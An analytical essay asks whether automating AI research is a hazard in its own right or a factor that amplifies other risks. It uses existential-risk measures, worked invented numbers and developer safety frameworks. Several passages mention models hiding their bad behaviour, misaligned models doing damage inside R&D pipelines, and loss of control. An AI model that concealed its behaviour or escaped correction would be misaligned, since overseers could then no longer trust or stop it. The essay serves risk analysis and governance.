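# Is AI research automation a hazard in its own right or a factor that raises other risks?

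## What AI research automation is and why its classification matters

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Most of the literature calls it automated AI research and development, or automated AI R&D. It can be as limited as a researcher asking a chatbot for a hypothesis to test, or as extensive as a team of AI agents taking a project from idea to finding with hardly any human help. Agents are models that run programs, read the results and choose the next step. Several of the companies that build the most capable models want to automate the whole process. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

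In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing" automated AI development (deliberately limiting its speed). But it is not obvious what kind of danger they were worried about. AI research automation might be a danger in its own right, as an engineered pandemic is, or it might only make pandemics, cyberattacks and other disasters more likely.

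### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Making one takes a large staff and an enormous amount of computing hardware ("compute"). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Turning that research into a product also takes a long final training run and a round of testing. In practice these steps overlap, and a bad test result can force the company to start again.

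AI research starts with ideas. A researcher might suspect, for example, that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. Researchers always have more ideas than compute to test them, so someone has to rank them. AI systems can do some of this ranking. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Still, people do more of the work at this stage than at any other. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model Claude still fell well short of people at choosing which goals to pursue. A test described in the same essay hints that the gap is closing. Anthropic collected moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a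 next step. By April 2026 the best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice more often than not, though Anthropic had deliberately picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement.

Once there is an idea, somebody has to write and debug the code for the experiment and find or generate the data. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). AI has changed data work too. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop at which an employee of a frontier company said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built by himself.

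The next step is running the experiment. Anthropic found that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at this when the experiment is well specified. In one project, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on the unsolved safety question of whether a weak model can be relied on to oversee a more capable one. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, shared their findings, and got much further than two human researchers had in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

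The final training run is the expensive part. Thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers over a huge body of data, and a run can last three months or more. Engineers have to watch for crashes and step in quickly. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days a person would normally have needed.

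Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents succeed at most checks on training runs but fail at most tasks involving complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier" in *Research acceleration* (2026).

In the last step before release, staff test what the model can do, how it behaves and whether it would help someone with a dangerous task. AI systems do much of the grading. Toner and colleagues describe how developers use one language model to grade another's output at massive scale, on tasks that once needed a human judge, and use the same method to filter training data.

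People are left mostly to choose goals and check results. Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck if staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues count safety and security research as part of AI R&D, while Toner and colleagues restrict the term to work that improves what AI systems can do. Under the broader definition, AI research automation includes work meant to make AI less dangerous, so anyone assessing its risk should first check which definition is being used.

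### From 1% to 26%

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its R&D work AI completes autonomously, with people supervising only at a high level. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September and cited in Chan and colleagues' paper on the intelligence explosion.

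The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at it. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement at all. The 26% is the share at which Claude "leads", one level below the top. No task that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. (IT之家 gives the starting point as under 1% in February, not 1% in March. Either way the rise took about half a year.)

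Every task that AI leads "autonomously" still involves a person. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the definition of "leads", under which the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't require that person to understand what they approve. The 26% figure therefore measures who does the work, not how well anyone follows it.

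### Why it happens behind closed doors

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before any release. Most AI research automation takes this form because a developer has its newest model before anyone else does, and that model is usually the best research assistant available. The staff who built the model also know which tasks suit it. The code it works on is private, and a company gains more from a better training method if its rivals have not seen it.

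Better software can also feed back into AI research sooner than better hardware. Better chips take years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can use an improved model almost immediately to help develop its successor, and then use that successor to help develop the next model.

This loop underlies the most dramatic forecasts about AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Current writers use the term for AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It is unclear whether one will happen, because new ideas may get harder to find and experiments need compute no matter how many automated researchers are available to run them. Toner and colleagues found no consensus among the experts at their workshop. They write that some observers see the start of the loop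 Good described, while others see something closer to the move from paper to digital spreadsheets.

If the acceleration happens, outsiders may be slow to notice. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model to the public would not help, because the risky use comes earlier, as Bodkin and colleagues argue.

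Even outside evaluators invited in by an AI developer can have trouble publishing what they find. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

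### Hazard or risk factor?

A hazard can itself cause the harm, as a fire can burn down a house. A risk factor raises the probability of a catastrophe, typically by making other hazards more likely or worse, as dry weather does with fires. Dry weather can't burn down a house without a spark, but a fire chief still has to take it into account. Scholars of existential risk, who study threats to humanity's survival and long-term future, have formal ways of measuring how much a risk factor adds to the probability of catastrophe.

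AI companies have had to take some position on this question, if only implicitly, in writing their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests its models for and what it does when a model has them. It relies on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, review or a halt. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that could seriously help a novice make a pathogen until it has safeguards against that use.

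Reaching a threshold need not mean that harm is close, because a threshold can be set to give early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

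Developers list AI research automation in their safety frameworks beside biological attack and cyberattack, but it leads to harm less directly. A pathogen infects people, and an intrusion shuts down a hospital's computers. Automated AI research produces things like shorter training runs, cleaner datasets and charts of test scores, which don't injure anyone by themselves. Harm follows only if somebody uses the results to build a model, and then either a person misuses that model or the model acts in ways its developer can't control.

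A model's knowledge of virology also injures nobody until somebody uses it in a laboratory, so the difference between it and AI research automation is less sharp than it looks. But with virology, the harm to expect is clearly an outbreak. With AI research automation, it could be an outbreak, a cyberattack, or AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop, which the literature calls loss of control. Much of the disagreement is about whether loss of control belongs to AI research automation itself or should be listed as a separate risk.

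Existing accounts of the danger tend not to distinguish hazards from risk factors. IFP, drawing on earlier research, gives two ways in which automated R&D could pose risks. It could bring forward risks that would otherwise have come later, perhaps much later. It could also reduce human oversight, "exacerbating risks that would otherwise arise or creating novel risks". A risk factor brings forward or exacerbates other risks, but creating novel ones sounds much more like a hazard, and IFP's description includes both. A survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite leaves the same ambiguity. In it, 14 ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary AI risk, but a person could give that answer while thinking of it as either a hazard or a risk factor.

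The classification affects what a regulator would ask. Suppose that Anthropic's 26% became 60% next year. A regulator who considers AI research automation a hazard would ask how to prevent it from doing harm, and might want to stop the number from rising further, while one who considers it a risk factor would ask how much the change adds to other risks. For example, they might ask how much sooner a model that can help design a pathogen will arrive, and whether vaccines will be ready by then.

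## How existential-risk studies define and measure a risk factor

Measuring how much AI research automation adds to other risks requires estimating indirect harm. Public health researchers have long done this, and Our World in Data's *Risk ratios, odds ratios, risk differences* (2023) explains how. Smoking, for example, kills people by causing cancer or heart disease, but statisticians can still estimate how many fewer people would die if nobody smoked.

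The philosopher Toby Ord set out a similar idea for existential risk in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He uses "existential risk" for a hazard that could destroy humanity or its long-term potential, such as an asteroid. He calls the opposite of a risk factor a security factor, which makes catastrophe less likely. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on the book, lists economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order among Ord's risk factors. Education, peace and prosperity are probably security factors. Ord thinks the mere threat of a breakdown can be a risk factor, because it can cause discord or panic.

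### Ord's measure

Ord's main example is war between great powers. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he imagined a button that would rule out such a war for the next hundred years. Countries would then cooperate more and build fewer weapons, so they could deal better with other dangers. Ord guessed that pressing the button would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. He put the total risk for the century at one in six, so by his estimates great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. A reply to *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?* (Eevee, 2022) quotes Ord's conclusion from his book that great-power war adds more to existential risk than all natural risks combined, so a philanthropist may do better to work on preventing it than on detecting asteroids.

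The measure is a subtraction:

contribution of a factor = probability of catastrophe with the factor at its present level − probability of catastrophe with the factor at its minimum

For great-power war, the present level is today's chance of such a war and the minimum is zero. The result is in percentage points of existential risk, so Ord can compare a risk factor directly with a risk. However, as *Total existential risk* (2022) explains, such comparisons assume that catastrophes differ in probability but not in severity. That assumption is reasonable for events that end humanity's prospects altogether, but not for a regulator who also worries about a cyberattack that kills hundreds and a pandemic that kills millions. That regulator needs expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the harm from a success.

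In practice, a diplomat can at best make war slightly less likely, so the more relevant measure for the diplomat is the factor's marginal effect, meaning how fast the probability of catastrophe changes as the factor changes. On a graph with the factor on the horizontal axis and the probability of catastrophe on the vertical axis, the factor's contribution is how far the curve has risen between the factor's minimum and its current level, and its marginal effect is the slope of the curve at the current level.

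For AI research automation, the horizontal axis of the graph might show the share of R&D tasks that AI leads, such as Anthropic's 26%. Both measures could then be falsely reassuring if the risk barely rises until AI can do the whole job without people, and then rises sharply. At 26%, the curve would have hardly climbed and would still be nearly flat. To see the danger, a regulator would have to compare today's probability of catastrophe with the probability at a level of automation that no company has reached. The right minimum is also unclear. It could be no AI in AI research or the level in early 2026, and those baselines would give different contributions.

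The subtraction must also measure a change in the risk itself, not just a change in people's estimate of it. Ord made this distinction in a later update on the risks in his book. People have lowered the risk from climate change by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Scientists have also found evidence that the temperature will respond less to emissions than they had feared, which lowered their estimate of the risk but not the risk itself. If a company announced that its agents could run a research project from start to finish, many people would think catastrophe more likely, partly because of what those agents might do and partly because they would learn that AI in general was further along than they had thought. Only what the agents might do counts towards the contribution of AI research automation.

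### Why contributions do not add up to 100%

If a catastrophe needs both a war and an engineered virus, preventing either one would remove the whole risk, so by Ord's measure each contributes 100% of it. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that there is nothing wrong with this. Each contribution is calculated by removing one factor while leaving the others in place, and the contributions overlap.

Epidemiologists know that dividing an outcome among several causes is difficult. Krieger (2017) criticised a popular model of American health that credited 40% of health to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. Krieger argued that it is an error to force the causes to sum to 100%. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (2008) warns that the usual methods can give paradoxical or ambiguous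 answers when there are several risk factors, and proposes dividing the total according to the order in which the factors act. So an estimate that AI research automation accounts for 40% of the risk from AI would not imply that everything else accounts for only 60%.

A risk factor's size depends heavily on which risks it multiplies. Ord doubted that climate change could add much by making natural pandemics worse, because he put the existential risk from those pandemics at only one in 10,000 per century. If extreme warming had a one in 20 chance of happening and would make natural pandemics ten times as dangerous, it would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten, so a stress on governments that raised it by a tenth would add one percentage point. By the same logic, AI research automation could matter a great deal even if it left most risks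 unchanged, as long as it raised the largest one.

Ord also thought the concept was "dangerous", because it could tempt people to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Almost everything affects existential risk somehow. One reply to Eevee defines society's failure to take existential risks seriously enough as a risk factor that could be as large as all those risks combined. Calling AI research automation a risk factor is therefore a weak claim until somebody says which risks it raises and by how much.

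Being a risk factor also doesn't stop something from being a risk. Ord put the chance that climate change would itself cause an existential catastrophe at about one in 1,000, and guessed that it contributed between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor. Even great-power war has a direct side. poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, traces three kinds of path from great-power conflict to catastrophe:

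- International tension makes other risks worse, even if no war breaks out.
- A war kills everyone, or damages civilisation so badly that it never recovers. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so this would take a war some 30 times as deadly.
- Humanity survives a war but is too weak to withstand the next disaster.

poppinfresh estimates a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster from great-power war before 2100. But the model behind the estimate leaves out international tension, because its effects were too uncertain to put numbers on. Hostile countries cooperate less and hurry dangerous weapons into existence, but they also invest more in defences. Tension is the path that best fits the idea of a risk factor, so the estimate covers the more direct dangers and misses much of the amplification. Anybody who tries to model AI research automation will face the same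 temptation to count only the paths that are easy to quantify.

### Hazards, vulnerabilities and layers of defence

Other researchers divide up risk differently. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the extent of contact between the two. An earthquake (the hazard) is a risk only if buildings would collapse in one (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). Liu and colleagues think that researchers focus too much on hazards and so overlook slower, less dramatic ways for civilisation to collapse, and the laws and institutions that might prevent them.

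AI research automation could affect hazard, vulnerability and exposure, so it does not fit neatly under any one of the three terms. It looks like what Liu and colleagues call an active vulnerability, a weakness that human activity creates, often under competitive pressure, because companies choose to do it, whereas an earthquake is an external danger. But it could also make the hazard worse, for instance by producing a model that knows more about pathogens, and increase exposure by getting new models into power grids and hospitals sooner. Because the terms are multiplied together, if AI research automation made a hazard 20% worse and society 25% more vulnerable to it, the risk would rise by 50% with exposure unchanged.

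Liu and colleagues classify AI inconsistently. They name it among the technologies that pose existential hazards, but they list "misaligned" AI in their table of vulnerabilities. They also point out that narrower AI systems might simply lower the barriers to other existential risks, which is close to the risk-factor view.

Another approach starts from humanity's defences. The encyclopaedia entry *Existential risk factor* (2022) refers readers to *Defence in depth against human extinction* (2020), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, which describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe, and resilience keeps the survivors from dying out. Extinction happens only if all three fail. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each layer has a 50% chance of failing once any earlier layers have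 failed, a threat gets through all three 12.5% of the time. If each of those chances rises to 60%, the total rises to 21.6%.

Under this scheme, AI research automation affects risk by weakening or strengthening layers of defence. If it brings forward a model that can help design a pathogen, governments have less time to put prevention in place. If it also brings forward better tools for designing vaccines, response improves. The scheme is useful for thinking about risk factors, but it leaves open whether AI research automation could also be a hazard that the defences have to stop.

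Safety engineers use "hazard" more loosely than Ord's definitions would suggest. They mean any potential source of harm, so even a sealed tank of chlorine is a hazard. AI research automation easily qualifies, because it can produce a dangerous model. It would probably also qualify under a definition from the United Nations disaster office, summarised in *What could go wrong?*, which covers hazards that, combined with vulnerabilities and exposures, could set off a cascade of any number of steps ending in global catastrophe. Such broad definitions include too much. Under the engineers' definition, the electricity supply to a data centre is also a hazard if the data centre trains a dangerous model. Calling AI research automation a hazard in this sense therefore doesn't show that it has its own route to catastrophe.

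### Testing for a direct effect

An "own route" is hard to define. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* argues that the two categories hardly differ, at least in probability theory. If war makes a pandemic more likely, then learning that a pandemic has happened makes it more likely that a war has too. Because this relationship is symmetrical, the mathematics can't show which is the risk and which is the risk factor. One reply attributes the problem to the difficulty of defining causation. The equation relating force, mass and acceleration doesn't show a causal direction either, but everyone knows that pushing a sofa makes it move. Finding a cause requires asking what else would change if someone intervened to change one thing.

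Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method that separates a cause's direct effect from the effect it has through an intermediate step, called a mediator. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024) gives the example of a legal dispute over university admissions. One theory in the case was that admissions officers gave applicants they perceived as Asian American worse marks for personality, then rejected them because of those marks. The personality mark is the mediator, and a rejection caused by the worse mark is an indirect effect. There would also be a direct effect if perceiving an applicant as Asian American lowered the applicant's chances even when the officers gave the same personality mark they would have given without that perception.

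The plaintiff in that case objected to the indirect effect, which is a good reason not to assume that indirect effects are less serious.

To apply the test to AI research automation, one first lists the downstream hazards that it might make more likely or worse. One then imagines more AI research automation, with every hazard on the list held at the probability it would have had without the extra automation. For pandemics, one might imagine that better screening of synthetic DNA orders exactly cancels out whatever help the new models give to attackers. If catastrophe still becomes more likely, the remaining increase is a direct effect, and AI research automation is a hazard in its own right. If no increase remains, it is purely a risk factor.

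No one can run this experiment. Statisticians can compare large numbers of people to study admissions or the health effects of a chemical, but there is no comparable sample of global catastrophes. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* raises the question of how to estimate causal effects with so little precedent, and for now researchers have to rely on expert judgement. The test is still useful because it clarifies what experts would be disagreeing about.

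Hazards also have intermediate steps. Eevee points out that an engineered pandemic could wipe out humanity by causing famine or war, and that a misaligned AI might kill people using another hazard, such as a biological weapon. An analyst therefore needs a rule to avoid counting the same catastrophe twice. The example below counts each catastrophe under the hazard that started it, so a pandemic would count as loss of control if an out-of-control AI released the pathogen.

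### An example with invented numbers

Suppose AI research automation makes each of three independent hazards 1.5 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. These figures are made up.

| Hazard | Without AI research automation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 2% | 3% |
| War | 1% | 1.5% |
| Loss of control | 5% | 7.5% |
| At least one of the three | 7.8% | 11.6% |

The bottom row is slightly less than the sum of the others because two catastrophes could happen in the same period. It equals 1 minus the product of the chances of avoiding each catastrophe. Without AI research automation, that is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95), or 7.8%.

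By Ord's measure, AI research automation contributes 3.8 percentage points to total risk. Most of this comes from loss of control, which would add 2.4 points if it were the only risk to rise. At the margin, a policy that reduced the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.4 would lower the total by about three-quarters of a point, to 10.9%.

Real risks may not be independent. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord's book suggests checking a model at both extremes of overlap between risks. If no two of these catastrophes could happen together, the risk factor would raise the total risk from 8% to 12%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would raise the total from 5% to 7.5%. The factor contributes between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, which is substantial either way.

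So far AI research automation is purely a risk factor. It has no direct effect on the total risk, which returns to 7.8% if all three hazards are held at their original levels.

If AI research automation also has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe directly, through none of the three hazards, the total risk becomes 13.4%, which is 5.6 points higher than without AI research automation. With only this direct route added to the original risks of 2% from pandemic, 1% from war and 5% from loss of control, the total is 9.67%, or 1.84 points above the original 7.83%. About a third of the increase is therefore direct, and the rest comes from making the other hazards worse.

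Suppose a second analyst accepts every one of these probabilities but thinks losing control of AI is just what happens when AI research automation goes wrong, and so removes loss of control from the list of hazards. The 5% risk is still there, but the test no longer holds it fixed. The test returns only pandemic and war to their original levels, leaving loss of control at 7.5% and the new route at 2%. The total is 12.05%, so 4.22 of the 5.6 points now count as direct.

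| Hazards on the list | Direct part of the 5.6-point increase | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, war, loss of control | 1.8 points | 33% |
| Pandemic, war | 4.2 points | 76% |
| Pandemic, war, loss of control and the new route | 0 points | 0% |

In the last row, a third analyst names the new route and adds it to the list. The direct effect disappears, although the total risk is unchanged. The label can also change without the extra 2%. In the first version of the example, where AI research automation only multiplied other risks, removing loss of control from the list would turn 2.4 of the 3.8 points into a direct effect.

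Whether AI research automation counts as a hazard or a risk factor depends on which other hazards are listed. Two people can agree on every probability and still classify it differently because their lists differ, so neither classification means much until they say what else they have listed. Some writers go further and say that the right label depends on the purpose of the classification.

But some lists are more sensible than others. Loss of control has a good claim to its own line, as pandemics and wars do, because people could lose control of an AI system that human researchers had designed entirely by hand. The 5% in the example represents that risk. A catastrophe that could happen only through automated research has a much weaker claim to a separate line, because listing it would rule out a direct effect of automation by definition. The first analyst therefore has the best list, and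 the important question is whether anything like the extra 2% exists in reality.

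## The case that it amplifies other risks

On the amplifier view, that extra 2% should be zero or close to it. AI research automation matters because it raises the risk of pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control, much as dry weather raises the risk of fires.

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has made something close to this view official policy. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that models good at machine-learning research could leave society less able to manage the risks of AI in general. It says their research ability may be a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor" on several paths to severe harm. The company's examples are misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and structural risks. The last term usually means harms that come from how AI changes institutions and markets, even if no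 person or model sets out to cause them.

In its safety framework, Amazon describes the danger of automated AI R&D in terms of the models it would produce, such as ones that speed up the development of biological weapons or new methods of cyberattack.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eighteen described automated AI research as amplifying all other AI risks. "It just speeds up other threat models," one said. Another called it a "superset worry", which is a slightly different claim, because a superset would contain the other risks and not just enlarge them. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the result shows that the view is common among researchers willing to discuss the subject, but not that most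 AI researchers hold it.

### What the merger with misalignment suggests

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in April 2026, merged machine-learning research and misalignment into a single risk domain. The previous version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), had a separate section on misalignment that the company described as exploratory. The company also changed its description of research ability from a risk factor for "other" pathways to one for "several", presumably because misalignment was no longer a separate domain.

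The list of changes in version 3.1 gives no reason for the merger. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, suggests that the two risks have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post by Google DeepMind staff, supports that explanation. It points out that a model able to speed up AI research might act without direction, and that companies would probably build such a model into their process for developing and deploying AI. A misaligned model would then be in a good position to do damage.

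The merger fits awkwardly with the risk-factor wording, because misalignment is now both part of the domain and one of the risks the domain is supposed to make worse. In the invented example above, an analyst who stopped listing loss of control separately ended up counting much of automation's indirect effect as direct, though no probability had changed. Google DeepMind's merged domain could lead to the same result.

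Google DeepMind probably hasn't changed its mind about how automating AI research leads to harm. The "Loss of Control" chapter of *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on one of its models, assesses research risks and loss-of-control risks separately. The company probably still sees these as two risks and thinks that research automation amplifies loss of control more directly than it amplifies other risks.

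The 2025 version also listed ways in which research ability could be dangerous. It could tempt companies to deploy models more widely, and outsiders who obtained a model with this ability could use it to build other powerful models. It might also "indicate" that a model is better able to undermine human control. Because an indication isn't a cause, this last item alone would add nothing to AI research automation's contribution under Ord's measure.

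### Less time for defenders

The simplest way AI research automation could amplify other risks is to make them arrive sooner. If a company gives more of its research to AI systems and its models improve faster as a result, a model that can help design a pathogen could arrive in, say, one year instead of two.

Chan, Winter and colleagues think automating AI research would leave governments less time to steer away from a danger, for example by agreeing not to develop a certain capability, and leave everyone less time to adapt to it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that it already takes years to understand a new technology and work out a response. They worry that governments in a hurry would pass restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Researchers raised some version of this fear in 17 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues.

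A little arithmetic shows how the lost time turns into risk. If defenders start work today, the period in which society is exposed to a new capability is

exposed period = time defenders need − (time until the capability arrives at today's pace ÷ speed-up)

Suppose defenders need 18 months to build vaccine plants, and the AI capability those plants are meant to protect against is 24 months away. At today's pace, they finish six months early. If AI progress doubles in speed but construction still takes 18 months, the capability arrives after 12 months and society is exposed for six. At ten times the speed, it is exposed for almost 16 months.

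Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that research effort keeps producing results as it has in the past and that nothing else, such as a shortage of compute, slows progress.

However fast research goes, the exposed period in this example can't exceed 18 months, because that is how long the defenders need. Cutting that time to 12 months would help at any speed. If the defenders wait until the capability arrives before they start, society is exposed for the full 18 months even with no speed-up, and faster research changes only when that period starts. The mechanism therefore depends on governments making good use of the time they have. Whether lost time raises the total risk or just moves it earlier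 is a separate question.

The mechanism also fails if AI research does not get much faster. In its October report, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, although AI was automating some components. Even a big acceleration might leave defenders some time. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that AI could far surpass people at mathematics or hacking long before it does so at everything else, and that new physical technologies need experiments, supply chains and permits. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that rapid progress might also frighten politicians into acting sooner.

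### Attack and defence at different speeds

So far the example has assumed that AI speeds up only the danger. If it also speeds up the defenders, they don't have to keep pace exactly. They need 18 months and the capability is 24 months away, so they finish late only if their work speeds up less than three-quarters as much as AI progress does. If AI progress doubles in speed and the vaccine plants are built 1.5 times as fast, the plants and the capability are both ready after 12 months.

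Biology is the worrying case. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but Chan, Winter and colleagues observe that a virus copies itself and spreads without help. People must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person after another, and AI can do much less to speed up those steps. The attacker could therefore gain an advantage even if AI helped equally with both designs.

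Cyberattacks may be different, because both sides work mostly with software. An AI system that finds a flaw can help a criminal exploit it or help the software's maker fix it, and the fix can spread as quickly as the attack. Chan, Winter and colleagues think that defence in such digital domains could keep pace. Similarly, Google DeepMind considers defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats hard to build, but expects automated cyber defence and changes in people's behaviour to limit the damage from a stolen hacking model. However, Chan, Winter and colleagues add that organisations can slow their own defenders down. For example, a hospital may have a fix for weeks before anyone has permission to restart the machines that need it.

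The order in which capabilities arrive matters as well as their speed. A model that can provide instructions for making a pathogen is much more dangerous if it arrives before reliable safeguards against misuse than after. Chan, Padarath and colleagues give an example in which automation would help. If AI could forecast when and how attackers might strike before it could give them much help building weapons, society would be better defended at every level of weapons capability.

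Automating AI research may also improve capabilities faster than safeguards, because automated researchers make the fastest progress where they can check their results quickly. A developer can measure whether a model has become better at programming by giving it programming problems. It is harder to measure whether a model has become safer, particularly if the model hides its bad behaviour.

But the same argument should make people less confident about the biological case. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend on slow, noisy and expensive feedback from the real world. Someone designing a virus needs laboratory results too. The virus's great advantage comes only after its release, so the mechanism is strongest if AI can do most of the design work without experiments.

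Even if attack gains an advantage over defence, the outcome could be stable if using a weapon would be ruinous for the user. Some scholars believe nuclear weapons have kept the peace this way, though others dispute it, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge. Deterrence works only if others can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. It might restrain a government with a powerful cyber weapon, but it would do little to stop a small group from releasing a pathogen anonymously.

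### A stolen research model

AI research automation can also worsen other hazards if a model is stolen. Someone who steals a model's weights, the huge set of numbers that largely make it up, may be able to remove its safeguards and run it on their own chips. The stolen model might already help the thief with a dangerous subject such as virology. If it can also do AI research, it can help them build more models, including ones with dangerous abilities that it lacks.

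Google DeepMind thinks that if a model could do all the work of one of the company's research teams, someone who stole it and had enough compute could quickly reach capabilities far beyond the others in its framework. The company warns that the result could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence against the systems the thief built.

Compute is the main obstacle for someone who steals a model, though it may be a smaller one than it seems. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers OpenAI could run at once. Its chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day. That works out to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level models need about as much compute to run as today's models do. A thief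 with one ten-thousandth of OpenAI's capacity could therefore run about 2,000, which is still a large research staff. But the thief would need more chips to run their experiments and train the new model, and for a frontier model that would be enormously expensive.

Google DeepMind expects research to speed up because of whole systems of models integrated into a company's workflows, so a thief who stole the weights without the surrounding tools would gain less. The company says this about models that accelerate research but doesn't repeat it for models that could replace a whole research team, perhaps because such a model could rebuild many of the tools itself.

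A thief would also gain less if they could soon download an equally good model legally. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Open models don't reduce the danger, though, because if a research-capable model is free to download, anyone with enough chips can do what the thief would have done.

### Why protect against the hazards and not the research?

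Lost time, uneven progress and theft each cause harm through something else, such as an outbreak or a cyberattack. The best argument for the amplifier view is that faster research would be harmless without these downstream hazards. If DNA suppliers caught every dangerous order, software makers fixed every serious flaw before anyone exploited it, and people could correct or switch off any AI system, a company that did a year of AI research in five weeks would have better models and nobody would be hurt. If that is right, governments should protect people from the downstream hazards and leave the research alone.

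Protection of this kind works whatever the source of the danger. Screening DNA orders can stop a terrorist who has never used AI, and a vaccine plant is useful in a natural pandemic. A limit on AI research does neither. It also delays medical cures, and it may delay safety research if the same automated researchers also do safety research. One researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that AI might pass a fixed threshold without much happening, and that society could harm itself by banning progress beyond it.

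However, knowing where harm occurs is not enough to determine where it is easiest to prevent. Cigarettes would be much less dangerous if doctors could cure cancer and heart disease, but governments don't leave smoking alone while they wait for the cures. The argument also assumes that people could keep every AI system under control no matter how fast companies developed new ones. If the speed itself made control impossible, nobody could remove the hazard of uncontrolled AI and leave the research alone.

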